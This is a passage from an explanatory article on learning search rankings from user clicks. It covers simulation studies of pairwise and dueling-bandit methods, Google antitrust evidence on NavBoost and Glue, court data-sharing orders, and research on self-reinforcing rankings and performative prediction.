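In the 2018 tests, a program simulated users on five datasets with human relevance labels. It picked a query at random, showed ten results and used the labels to generate clicks. "Perfect" users looked at every result, always clicked the best pages and never clicked useless ones. Other simulated users made more mistakes. On a Microsoft dataset with perfect users, the pairwise method scored 0.427 after 10,000 searches, compared with 0.331 for dueling bandits.

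These users always read from the top down, which may have given the pairwise method an unfair advantage, because it assumes they do. Oosterhuis and de Rijke therefore ran a harder test in 2019, with a million searches per run and some users whose clicks were almost random. When these users looked at a page, they clicked it 60% of the time if it was perfect and 40% if it was useless. In one version they read from the top down, and in the other they looked at each result independently, with probability 1 for the first position, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on.

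The table gives the final scores on the Microsoft data and on data from Istella, an Italian search engine.

| Simulated users | Microsoft, dueling bandits | Microsoft, pairwise | Istella, dueling bandits | Istella, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.592 |
| Almost random, top down | 0.320 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| Almost random, independent looks | 0.320 | 0.424 | 0.422 | 0.570 |

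The pairwise method beat dueling bandits every time, and breaking its assumption about reading order did no visible harm. With perfect users, dueling bandits needed a million searches to score about as well as the pairwise method had after 10,000 in the earlier test. Noisy clicks weren't the only reason. When Oosterhuis and de Rijke gave dueling bandits the correct winner of every comparison, it still scored only 0.438 on the Microsoft data, slightly below the pairwise method learning from perfect users' clicks. They had no theoretical explanation for the size of the gap.

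The choice of model also affects how quickly people get good results. In the 2018 tests, a small neural network trained with the pairwise method eventually outperformed a linear ranker, but it took between 3,000 and 20,000 searches to catch up, depending on the amount of noise.

### Online ranking in 2026

Researchers are now using the pairwise method without a central search company. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes RankGuard, in which each person's computer trains its own ranker on that person's clicks and sends copies to a few others. A computer that receives a ranker checks how well that ranker explains the owner's past clicks, after correcting for the effect of position on clicks. The better the ranker explains them, the more the computer blends it into its own. This also defends against people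 who send harmful rankers on purpose.

The researchers simulated 100 computers, 20 of them malicious, on four datasets with three kinds of user. After 30,000 searches, or 300 per computer, RankGuard scored between 0.391 and 0.404 on Microsoft data with perfect users, depending on which of three standard attacks the malicious computers used. Computers that learned alone scored 0.326, and those given perfect information about which rankers to trust scored 0.415. Sharing helped much less when clicks were noisy. On the Istella data with users who clicked broadly, RankGuard scored between 0.274 and 0.303, about the same as the 0.287 for learning alone and far below the 0.531 reached with perfect information.

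Gregoriadis and colleagues suggest that RankGuard could follow people's changing interests by checking new rankers against recent searches only. They didn't test this, because the simulated users' interests stayed the same.

*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different part of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher rewards. This is difficult for ranking because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose and order ten results from 125 pages.

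The method first estimates each page's exposure, the average attention it gets across the rankings the engine might show. If the first position gets 1 unit of attention and the second gets 0.5, a page that comes first in 70% of rankings and second in the rest has an exposure of 0.85. Engineers can then write a goal, such as giving relevant pages the most attention or dividing attention fairly, as a formula using exposure, and the program works out how to change the scores.

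On a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 queries, with 100 sampled rankings per estimate, the method scored 0.4815, against 0.4788 for the best alternative. On Istella data, the final scores did not differ meaningfully. The main gain was speed, as the method needed about 2,500 passes through the training data instead of 7,500.

These results have two limitations. The program learned from expert labels, not clicks, although the same formulas can use relevance estimated from clicks. Oosterhuis and colleagues also found a mistake in their derivation just before publication. They printed a correction but didn't have time to repeat the experiments, so the scores come from the uncorrected version.

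### Simulated clicks and real users

The evidence that the pairwise method beats dueling bandits comes entirely from simulations, as do the RankGuard results. In a simulation, researchers can repeat a test 125 times, control the noise exactly and measure quality at every step without giving anyone bad results. None of these studies tested whether the pairwise method's advantage holds with real users, though I expect it would, because the advantage was large under very different kinds of clicking.

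The simulated users also agree with the human raters, because the program generates their clicks from the raters' labels. The tests therefore can't show whether a ranker would learn something about real users that the raters had missed, which is one of the main reasons to learn from behaviour. The program also picks every query with equal probability, while a real engine gets a few queries constantly and most others rarely.

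Oosterhuis and de Rijke argued in 2019 that further simulations were unlikely to give more reliable answers and called for experiments with real users. The live Yahoo test used real people, but its ranker learned from a stored log and stayed fixed during the comparison. A live test of learning during use would also have to follow people long enough to see how they react to the changing results. Ten bad results don't affect a simulated user's next search, but a real user may try different words, switch to another engine or stop asking that kind of question.

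## What is known of Google's use of user behaviour

Search companies seldom explain how their live systems learn from users, so most of the evidence so far has come from research papers, patents and simulations. The best public information about a working system comes from an antitrust case. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice and several states sued Google over the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The plaintiffs argued that the deals gave Google more data on users' behaviour than any rival could collect, so both sides had to explain what that data does.

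The evidence varies in reliability. Engineers wrote the internal slides for colleagues, sometimes to win an argument. Witnesses testified under oath, but each expert witness worked for one side. The judge weighed all this evidence, though he wrote in 2025 that his court has no expertise in the business of search engines. Many figures are blacked out in the public copies of the documents.

### Learning by induction

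Eric Lehman, a senior engineer who worked on ranking at Google, wrote in *Ranking*, his slides for an internal meeting: “We do not understand documents. We fake it.” He explained that Google hardly looked at the documents themselves. It recorded how people reacted to each one, and if they responded well, it assumed the document was good. He called this a gross simplification, but also the source of Google's “magic”.

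Lehman wrote that search works "by induction", meaning that each searcher benefits from the reactions of earlier users and leaves reactions that help later ones. The term comes from mathematics, where a proof by induction shows that a statement is true in a first case, and that if it is true in any one case, it is also true in the next.

A search engine is weakest in the first case, because users have not yet reacted to a new page, such as page D in the table of counts. Lehman admitted that Google could "look stupid" when a document was new, recently changed or rarely shown. The comparison with mathematics also fails because a search engine, unlike a proof, can pass on mistakes.

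The slides predate Google's use of large language models in ranking, and these models can get much more from a page's text. By early 2025, Google was rethinking its whole search system around them, according to notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Nayak is Google's vice president of search.

### Pages designed to get answers

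Lehman told his colleagues that they had to design results pages that not only served the user but that Google could also learn from. If search depends on users' reactions, a page that satisfies people but records nothing useful is a problem.

According to another Google presentation, a results page should present the user with an implicit question, enough background to answer it, and a way to respond. In the traditional list of ten blue links, the question is which result is best. The titles and extracts provide the background, and the user answers with a click. Image search presents the same question with thumbnails, and users answer by clicking or hovering over one. The presenter argued that Google's results were great because of the bland design that critics used to mock.

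The presenter's less successful example was a card of facts about an animal, which some users had to tap to see in full. In one version, a tap meant that the user wanted an overview and a list of the animal's subgroups. In another, users could tell so little about what would appear that a tap could have meant almost anything. The presenter wanted every tap and click to have a clear meaning, because these actions stand out in a log.

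The researchers in earlier sections mostly took the log as given and tried to correct it, but Google can change the page to make the log easier to interpret. Even with a good page design, Google learns less from clicks than the presenter suggested, because a click shows only which result seemed best among those the person saw.

### From logged events to judgements

Google's *Logging & Ranking*, another internal presentation, describes how engineers translate logged clicks, swipes, scrolls and pauses into judgements of the results. They start with a small set of results whose quality they already know, for example because raters have judged them. They look at what users did with those results, then search for the same patterns in the rest of the log.

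As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that raters call half of the results good, and that 60% of clicks on good results are long, compared with 20% on bad ones. A long click is then three times as likely to come from a good result, which raises the chance that the result is good from 50% to 75%. A second long click, from someone who behaves independently of the first person, raises it to 90%. The engine can apply the same calculation to billions of clicks on results that no rater has seen.

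People behave too erratically for any single pattern to be reliable. The presenter asked colleagues which result is bad if someone clicks on three. The likely answer was all three, because someone who needs three clicks probably has a hard query. The challenge is to work out which result was the most promising. Chapelle and Zhang's simplified click model would have counted the third click as a success.

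According to the presentation, people at Google had worked on this translation for more than 15 years, because even a slight improvement applies to about a billion searches the next day. The translation was also getting harder as results pages became more complicated.

The presenter called learning from logs the main mechanism behind ranking and said that all of Google's major machine-learning systems for ranking relied on logs. The presenter also admitted to "selling something", as he or she wanted to persuade the people in charge of logging to keep the ranking team's needs in mind. "Main" may therefore be an overstatement, though Lehman's slides support the general point.

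### NavBoost

The best-known product of this work is NavBoost, a system that stores which pages people clicked for each query. Lehman testified that it involves no machine learning. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes him calling it “just a big table”, which might record that one document got two clicks for a query and another got three.

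Nayak added in the 2025 call that NavBoost keeps separate counts by location and device type, and that Google can use the table in both directions, from a query to the documents people clicked or from a document to the queries that led to it. He also said the table covers the most recent 13 months of data, down from 18.

Another engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, spent years developing NavBoost. In notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), he listed it as one of the main parts of a page's score, along with the page's quality and its match to the query. He also said that "clicks" historically meant how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. That measure sounds more like dwell time than Lehman's simple count. Lehman may have simplified the system for the court, or the two men may have described different stages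 of the calculation.

Kim is also the first inventor on the patent for weighting clicks by their length. According to the notes, he has many patents related to NavBoost. Something similar therefore probably reached the live engine, but nobody has confirmed the patent's example weights.

Engineers shape most of Google's signals by hand. They study the data, choose a mathematical curve and decide where its thresholds should go. According to Kim, this lets them find and fix a signal that breaks, which is harder in a system that learns everything by itself. But Google sets some of NavBoost's parameters instead by finding the values that produce the best scores from human raters. Google also avoids simply predicting clicks, according to Nayak, and had to correct an early signal that reinforced its own ranking.

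The notes of both calls need to be read with some care. They record conversations between Google's engineers and an expert witness for Google, with its lawyers present, and neither engineer was under oath. Google was then arguing that rivals could use its data to copy its system, so it had a reason to stress how much the data reveals.

### What a table cannot remember

NavBoost, like any table of counts, is of little use for rare queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's September ruling on remedies, cites a document in which rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct queries.

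For these, Google relies more on trained models such as RankEmbed, a neural network that turns queries and pages into lists of numbers, so that those with similar meanings get similar lists. It can find a suitable page even if the page doesn't contain the query's words. Google trains it on raters' scores and a sample of search logs.

Lehman testified that RankEmbed produces better results than earlier ranking models from a hundredth of the data. The exact amount is unclear, because the court describes a share of 70 days of logs, with the percentage blacked out, while the notes of Nayak's call describe a sample from a single month. Nayak testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful for rare queries, but according to the notes, RankEmbed can do badly on them. The later version may handle them better. How much behaviour data Google needs depends on its use, and a table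 needs far more than a model that recognises meaning.

### Glue and the "nice pictures" query

NavBoost covers ordinary web results, while Google's Glue system covers the whole results page, including maps, pictures and boxes of facts. In the September ruling, the District Court describes Glue's data as a "super query log" containing the query, the user's location and device, everything the page displayed, and what the user did there, including clicks, hovers and time spent on the page. According to a Google court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, the data also includes the order of the results and goes back 13 months.

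Glue converts different kinds of behaviour into a common measure, so Google can compare a click on a web page with a swipe through a row of pictures. Google uses the comparison to decide whether and where to show a feature such as the row of pictures.

Thirteen months of history can be a disadvantage when the meaning of a query suddenly changes, so Google also has Instant Glue, which uses the same kinds of signal but only from the last 24 hours. According to a 2021 internal document, new behaviour reaches it in about ten minutes.

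A Google document from 2018 uses the query "nice pictures" as an example. Most people who type it presumably want attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, France, they mainly wanted news and photographs from the city. Instant Glue would respond by removing the usual block of pictures from the results.

The long table couldn't do this alone, because an ordinary day supplies about 0.25% of the clicks in 13 months. Even if a hundred times as many people as usual typed "nice pictures" on the day of the attack, they would account for only a fifth of the table's clicks for that query, and the rest would still come from people who wanted attractive images.

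Once most people had gone back to wanting attractive images, that fifth would remain in the 13-month table for over a year, whereas Instant Glue would drop it after a day. Keeping data for only a short time therefore limits the kind of drift in the earthquake example, but it leaves much less data for each query, so it must work best for queries that many people type at once. Google has not disclosed how it balances the two systems.

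### An experiment with less data

Edward Fox, a computer scientist who testified for Google, tried to measure how much worse Google would be with less user data, which the evidence above does not establish. Google retrained six parts of its ranking system on less user data, and Fox compared the results with those from a frozen copy of the normal system. The public figures appear in the slides of the plaintiffs' expert, *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023).

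The comparison used IS4@5, a Google measure based on human ratings of the first five items on a results page. For scale, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower Google's quality score by about half a point.

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Google with normal data and with less data | 0.113 ± 0.117 |
| Google with and without Wikipedia | About 0.5 |
| Google and Bing | 3.924 ± 0.328 |

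The loss from using less data was about 3% of the gap between Google and Bing, and given the margin of error, there may have been no loss. Fox concluded that user data did not account for the other 97%. He testified that he had guesses about what did, but didn't know.

The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. It tested the amount of data that six components used, and nobody ran Google without any behaviour data. The loss of 0.113 points also looks less trivial when compared with the loss from removing Wikipedia, one of the most useful sites on the web. It is nearly a quarter as large, and nearly half as large at the top of the margin of error.

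### Oard's objections

Douglas Oard argued that Fox had overstated the gap with Bing. Google trains its ranking components partly on the same kind of human ratings that produce the score, while Bing does not, which gives Google an advantage on that score. The raters also saw only the mobile versions of the results, and a 2020 Google document described the two engines as comparable on desktop computers. When Google collected some of Bing's results for comparison, Bing didn't have the user's location, which made its answers to local queries worse.

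These criticisms of the gap are fair, but they do little to strengthen the case for user data. If the true gap were half as large, the measured loss would still be only about 6% of it.

Oard raised more serious objections to the loss itself. Google chose the six components for their expected effect on the ordinary web links, and left out others that help with spelling, indexing and arranging the whole page. Fox never stated that Google had retrained Glue. Since Glue helps decide which features appear and where, the experiment may have kept much of the benefit of the data it was supposed to remove.

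The measure may also have hidden some of the damage. It gives the first five positions weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If a map and a box of facts take the first two positions, the web links below them carry only about a third of the total weight. Even a much worse ranking of those links would have a limited effect on the score.

Google's documents warn that raters may not understand technical queries, can't judge popularity accurately and tend to undervalue fresh results. A frozen system can't measure freshness in any case, because it receives no new behaviour data. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected the effect of losing Instant Glue on the day of an attack.

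Engineers also use the data in ways that retraining doesn't capture. Nayak described looking through queries with low scores to work out what Google was missing, and Google uses the results of live tests to decide which changes to release. A company with fewer searches would have less of this evidence.

Oard's public slides give no estimate of how much these omissions would add to the measured loss. He reported a substantial effect on rare queries, which would fit what is known about NavBoost, but the figures are blacked out. The experiment is good evidence that six components could work with less data without losing much on this measure, but weak evidence about the value of user data to Google as a whole.

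### Diminishing returns

Both sides accepted that each extra piece of data is worth less than the one before. Nayak testified that Google looks for a "sweet spot", where the value of more data has started to fall and the cost of processing it has risen. He also said in the 2025 call that Google's machine-learning models had been using less and less data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth.

Oard replied that extra data still helps when returns are diminishing, and that the optimal amount for Google is far more than its rivals can collect. He estimated that Bing needs more than 13 years to collect as much data as Google does in 13 months. The court put it at more than 17 years. We therefore can't infer much about how extra data would help Bing from Google's decision to cut the click data NavBoost uses from 18 months to 13. Google may also have dropped the oldest clicks because they were out of date.

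The court largely agreed with the plaintiffs, finding in 2024 that user data is a critical input at every stage of search and directly improves quality. It also found that Google stores large amounts of this data because it is worth more than it costs to store. In 2025, the court concluded that the advantage from user data is greatest for rare, local and fresh queries. Bing's representative testified that Bing struggles with these queries partly because it receives them so rarely.

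The court was less convinced that search behaviour improves generative AI. Google had considered using clicks and queries in the initial training of its Gemini models, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. The plaintiffs also failed to show that this data made Google's AI answers better than its competitors'. The court therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train those models.

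At an earlier stage of the case, Google's expert Fox had played down the value of more user data. At the remedies hearing, another of Google's experts, James Allan, warned that rivals could use the data to train a language model to mimic Google's rankings. Both claims could be true, because the Glue data contains the order of Google's results, and a rival could copy that order without learning anything from the clicks. Allan also accepted that he was asking whether rivals could improve, not whether they could match Google.

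### Orders to share the data

The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, filed on 5 December, orders Google to give qualified competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed. Google must do so at least twice, at marginal cost and with privacy safeguards, but it does not have to share its algorithms or ranking signals. The court wanted more than one release because training data goes out of date. The accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) adds that competitors must show every year that they still qualify.

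In May 2026, Mehta refused to pause the order because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard reported that the plaintiffs must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and that Google can then ask again for a pause. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 30 October Mehta was worried about how long the preparations were taking.

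Both sides have appealed. Google wants to overturn the monopoly ruling and the order to share data (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, October 2026). The government wants tougher remedies, including an end to the payments Google makes to Apple and others from its search advertising (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

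The European Commission adopted its own order on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. The order, set out in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, requires Google to share queries, rankings, clicks and views with eligible search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. Each recipient can have access for up to five years. Google must provide the anonymised dataset by November 2026 and a final price by January 2027.

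To protect users, Google will remove exact times, very long queries and queries with rare terms such as full names and street addresses. It will also replace precise dwell times with ranges, and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. These measures will make it harder for rivals to learn about unusual queries, which they need the most help with. Rivals could still be much better off than under Google's first proposal, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries.

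PPC Land reports that recipients will get daily records, but each record will be at least seven days old. A rival could use these records to build something like NavBoost, but not Instant Glue. If an attack changed the meaning of "nice pictures", the change would not appear in the shared data for at least a week.

Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the decision would force it to share people's private searches without enough anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The Commission believes its technical and contractual protections make the risk of identifying anyone insignificant.

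## How a ranking reinforces itself

Google's click data reflects Google's own rankings, because people could only click on results that Google showed them. This is a problem both for Google and for any competitor that receives the data. If clicks determine the ranking, a page can stay first because being first brought it more clicks.

### Two pages for one query

Suppose an engine has two pages for a query and ranks them by their total clicks. Everyone looks at the first result, and 40% of people also look at the second. The top page satisfies 50% of the people who look at it, and the lower page satisfies 70%. If people click exactly the pages that satisfy them, 100 searches bring the top page 50 clicks and the lower page 40 × 0.7 = 28. The worse page stays on top, and its lead grows by 22 clicks with every 100 searches. After a year, the click totals would seem to be overwhelming evidence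 that the worse page is better.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of people each page satisfies, and e₁ and e₂ the shares who look at each position. The lower page catches up only if

r₂e₂ > r₁e₁.

Here e₁ is 2.5 times e₂, so to displace the top page, the lower page would have to satisfy more than 2.5 times as many people. That would be over 125% of people, which is impossible. No page could displace a top page that satisfies more than 40%.

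If the better page starts on top instead, it gets 70 clicks to the other's 20. Either order therefore sustains itself, and early luck matters a lot. If both pages start with no clicks and the worse one is first, the better page has about a 39% chance of ever taking the lead, assuming clicks on the two pages are independent. If the worse page starts ten clicks ahead, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000.

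Even a page that meets the condition may take a long time to overtake the page above it. If the top page satisfied only 20% of people, the lower page would gain on it by 8 clicks per 100 searches, and would need 12,500 searches to make up a lead of 1,000 clicks. Deleting old clicks, as NavBoost does after 13 months, shortens this time, but it doesn't help a page that still gets fewer clicks than its rival.

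How easily pages get stuck depends on how much position matters. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which an ad in the first slot got 21% more clicks than it would have in the second. With an effect that small, the lower page in the example would move up if it satisfied a little over 60% of people, and it satisfies 70%. People may treat ads differently from ordinary results, so we can't assume the figure applies to both.

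### How accurate the correction has to be

Propensity weighting can stop a ranking from reinforcing itself by dividing each page's clicks by the chance that people looked at it. If 40% of people look at the second result, its 28 clicks become 28/0.4 = 70, and it moves up. But if the engine uses 60% by mistake, the 28 clicks become only 46.7, and the worse page stays first.

The opposite mistake causes a different problem. The table shows the corrected clicks per 100 searches when the engine re-estimates them from each new batch of clicks.

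| Assumed propensity | With the worse page first | With the better page first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Worse 50, better 46.7 | Better 70, worse 33.3 | The starting order stays |
| 0.4 (true) | Worse 50, better 70 | Better 70, worse 50 | The better page ends up first |
| 0.2 | Worse 50, better 140 | Better 70, worse 100 | The pages swap after every batch |

For these two pages, any assumed value between about 0.29 and 0.56 gives the right order from either starting order, so the estimate can be fairly rough. It has to be more accurate when the pages are closer in quality. If they satisfied 50% and 55% of people, the range would shrink to between 0.36 and 0.44.

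### Google's "currency conversion" example

Google had this problem with an early signal that compared how often it showed a link with how often people clicked it, according to the notes of Pandu Nayak's January 2025 call with Google's expert witness, a court exhibit on the U.S. Department of Justice's website. Google found that the link's position biased the result. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable without being better than the second, and using the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer developed a modified version that accounted for position.

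The signal was a click rate, so a page didn't benefit just from having been around longer. But using rates doesn't solve the problem on its own. In the two-page example, the worse page still ranks higher, because its click rate is 0.50 and the better page's is 0.28.

The signal's name is redacted in the published notes, which also omit the size of the effect and any explanation of the correction. The notes are good evidence that a major engine's staff recognised the loop and acted on it, but they don't show how many rankings it had affected.

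### How long a new page has to wait

Links can create a similar loop. An engine that uses PageRank puts heavily linked pages near the top, where more people find them and some add links of their own. *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze et al., 2007) calls this a "virtuous circle of limelight". The loop puts new pages that nobody links to at a disadvantage.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted links to the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both downloads. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. This doesn't prove that search engines were responsible, because people who only follow links also find well-linked pages more often. Cho and Roy couldn't observe the same web without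 search engines, so they compared two mathematical models.

In the surfing model, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, defined as the share of web users who like it. In the search model, people find pages only through one engine, which shows everyone the same list in order of popularity. Cho and Roy used data on clicks and links to estimate that visits in this model are proportional to popularity raised to the power of 2.25. If one page is nine times as popular as another, it gets nine times as many visits in the surfing model and 140 times as many in the search model.

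They then followed a new page that every visitor would like, but that only one person in 100 million liked at the start. It became popular in under 25 units of time through surfing, but took 1,650 through search, or 66 times as long. The page was close to invisible for nearly all of that time, and its popularity jumped almost immediately once enough people had noticed it.

The factor of 66 depends heavily on how obscure the page is at first. In the same equations, a page that starts with ten times as many admirers needs about 93 units of time through search and a little over 20 through surfing, so search still takes between four and five times as long.

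### Giving unseen pages a chance

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, called this the entrenchment problem and suggested moving a few unseen pages up the list at random. They tested a version of the idea with 962 volunteers, who used a website of jokes and quotations over 45 days. The volunteers could rate each item as funny, neutral or not funny, and the site ranked items by their number of funny votes. To imitate the turnover of pages on the web, they replaced each item after about 30 days with another that was equally funny according to earlier ratings.

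The researchers randomly split the visitors into two groups. One saw the ordinary popularity ranking. The other saw the same ranking, but with all the items that nobody had seen yet inserted in random order, starting at position 21. In the last 15 days of the experiment, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

This is evidence that exploration can improve a ranking that learns from its users. But jokes are a favourable case, because people looking for them may be happy to go past the first 20 results, while someone looking for a train timetable probably isn't. The visitors also chose which items to rate, so the votes may not reflect everything they saw.

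Based on simulations, Pandey and colleagues recommended that search engines fill about one place in ten with unseen pages, starting at the first or second position. In their main simulation, 1,000 users each made one visit a day to a collection of 10,000 pages, and pages lasted 18 months on average. Promoting unseen pages improved the average quality of the pages people visited. It became unnecessary when each page got around 1,000 visits a day, because there was then enough traffic for users to discover good pages even under a popularity ranking.

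Randomly reordering results may not be enough to raise a page that already has a poor click record. Suppose the engine swaps the two pages in the earlier example for 10% of searches. Per 100 searches, the worse page gets 47 clicks and the better one about 32, so ranking by total clicks still puts the worse page first. The engine would have to swap them in more than 30% of searches for the better page to get more clicks. It can do much better by comparing how often people click each page in the same position. When each is first, people click the worse page 50% of the time and the better one 70%.

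### Evidence that search spreads attention

*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) found evidence of the opposite in traffic and link figures for 28,164 websites. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links should get about ten times as much traffic. Under the search model, using the researchers' estimates, it should get about 63 times as much. In the data, it got only about six times as much over much of the range. Well-linked sites still got more visitors, but their advantage was smaller than either model predicted.

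Fortunato and colleagues explained this by dropping the assumption that everyone sees the same list. Most queries match only a small part of the web, so a page about a rare beetle can come first in a search for that beetle, even if millions of other pages have more links. When they added realistic numbers of matching pages to the search model, it fitted the traffic data closely.

The data in *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) have some weaknesses. The traffic came from people who had installed the Alexa toolbar, and it included visits that didn't start with a search. The traffic figures were for whole sites, but the link counts were only for their main pages. Fortunato and colleagues found the same pattern when they collected the data again after two months, but neither collection followed new sites over time. They also acknowledge other explanations,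 such as people preferring to link to pages that search engines don't already put at the top.

Both sides may be right, because they answered different questions. Cho and Roy asked how long a new page takes to rise in one list that everyone uses, while Fortunato and colleagues asked how traffic varies among sites that appear in many different lists. The beetle page can get plenty of readers even if the top result for "insects" doesn't change for years. Cho and Roy suggested that their model would suit a single query such as "XML", and the traffic study has no data on competition within a query. I therefore think entrenchment is a serious risk for broad queries with many good answers, but the claim that search concentrates attention across the whole web is much weaker.

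### When people's interests change too

The ranking in the two-page example got stuck even though people's preferences stayed the same. The loop can become stronger if seeing an item also changes how much someone likes it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). A recommender system selects items such as videos or products for people, usually without a query. In the model, a person's interest in an item is a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows it. The loop is degenerate if that number moves arbitrarily far from where it started. The researchers call the degeneracy weak if the number later comes back and strong if it moves away for good.

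For example, suppose someone's interest in an item rises by 0.01 when they click it and falls by 0.01 when they don't. At an interest of 0, they click half the time, so the average change is zero. At 1, they click about 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.0046. At −1, it falls by the same average amount. Small chance movements away from 0 therefore tend to grow.

Jiang and colleagues proved that weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy follows if each change also has a fixed maximum size and interest far from the middle moves outward by at least some minimum amount on average.

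These results describe what happens if a system keeps showing the same item forever. The choice of items affects how fast the system degenerates. Under the researchers' assumptions, a system that predicts interest perfectly and always shows the favourites degenerates fastest, because it keeps choosing the items whose appeal is already growing. Adding randomness usually slows degeneration, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find the items that people become hooked on most quickly.

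Even random recommendations from a fixed collection eventually lead to degeneracy in this model. One way to prevent it is to keep adding new items and limit how often each person sees any one of them. A search engine can't always limit repeats, since a bank's official website should still come first the hundredth time someone searches for it.

The evidence for this comes from theory and simulations. Other things also influence real people's interests, and people get bored. Whether a system can perform better by changing its users is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the system is designed to maximise.

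### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory of models that influence their own data. In this theory, a prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads.

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the data that people produce while the model is in use. At each retraining, engineers choose the weights with the smallest average error on the latest data:

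new θ = the weights that minimise error on D(current θ).

If this returns the weights the model already has, it has reached a stable point. Further retraining won't change anything. Whether the process gets there depends on three numbers:

- ε (epsilon), the sensitivity, limits how much the data can change. If the weights move a distance of 1, the data move at most ε. The measure is the "earth mover's distance", which takes account of both how much of the data has to move and how far.
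- γ (gamma), the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the error. If γ is large, the error rises steeply on both sides of the best weights, which makes it harder for changes in the data to move them.
- β (beta), the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the weights or the data change.

Suppose engineers retrain two different versions of a model, each on the data it produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the new versions is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. If ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts. With γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.6, and after ten rounds at most about 0.6% of the original distance to the stable point remains. If ε were 0.6, the factor would be 1.2 and the theorem would not guarantee convergence.

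Retraining might still settle in that case, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it never does when any one of the conditions fails. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise. The model learns to predict 1, which makes the outcome 0, so it learns to predict 0, which makes the outcome 1 again. The two pages that swapped after every batch kept alternating for much the same reason.

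Rankings don't fit this theory well. When two pages have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can swap them and change their clicks from 50 and 28 to 20 and 70. No finite ε bounds such a jump. Across millions of queries, the jumps may partly smooth out because different pairs swap at different weights. Choosing the order at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, would also smooth them.

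The theorem also doesn't directly cover neural networks, whose errors are generally not strongly convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by describing how the data change with a model's predictions rather than with its weights.

Engineers can also use a mixture of models, since there may be no single stable one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a result by Farina and Perdomo about learning methods whose average regret shrinks towards zero. If engineers save every version such a method produces and choose one at random for each use, the mixture approaches stability as the versions accumulate, however the data respond to the models. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a mixture can therefore settle even though every single prediction makes itself wrong.

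### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Ranking either page first is a stable outcome, even if that page is the worse one, because the top position brings the clicks that keep it there. When the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem hold, there cannot be two stable outcomes, but a single stable outcome is not necessarily the best one.

The paper's example is a biased coin with two kinds of toss. For the first kind, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. For the second, the chance is 0.5 − μ − εθ, and the model predicts 0.5 − θ. Here μ (mu) is the coin's natural bias, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

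Let both be 0.2. If θ starts at 0, the first retraining gives 0.20, the next 0.24, then 0.248, and θ approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts heads 75% of the time on the first kind of toss, and heads come up 75% of the time, so an engineer would see no reason in the new data to change the model.

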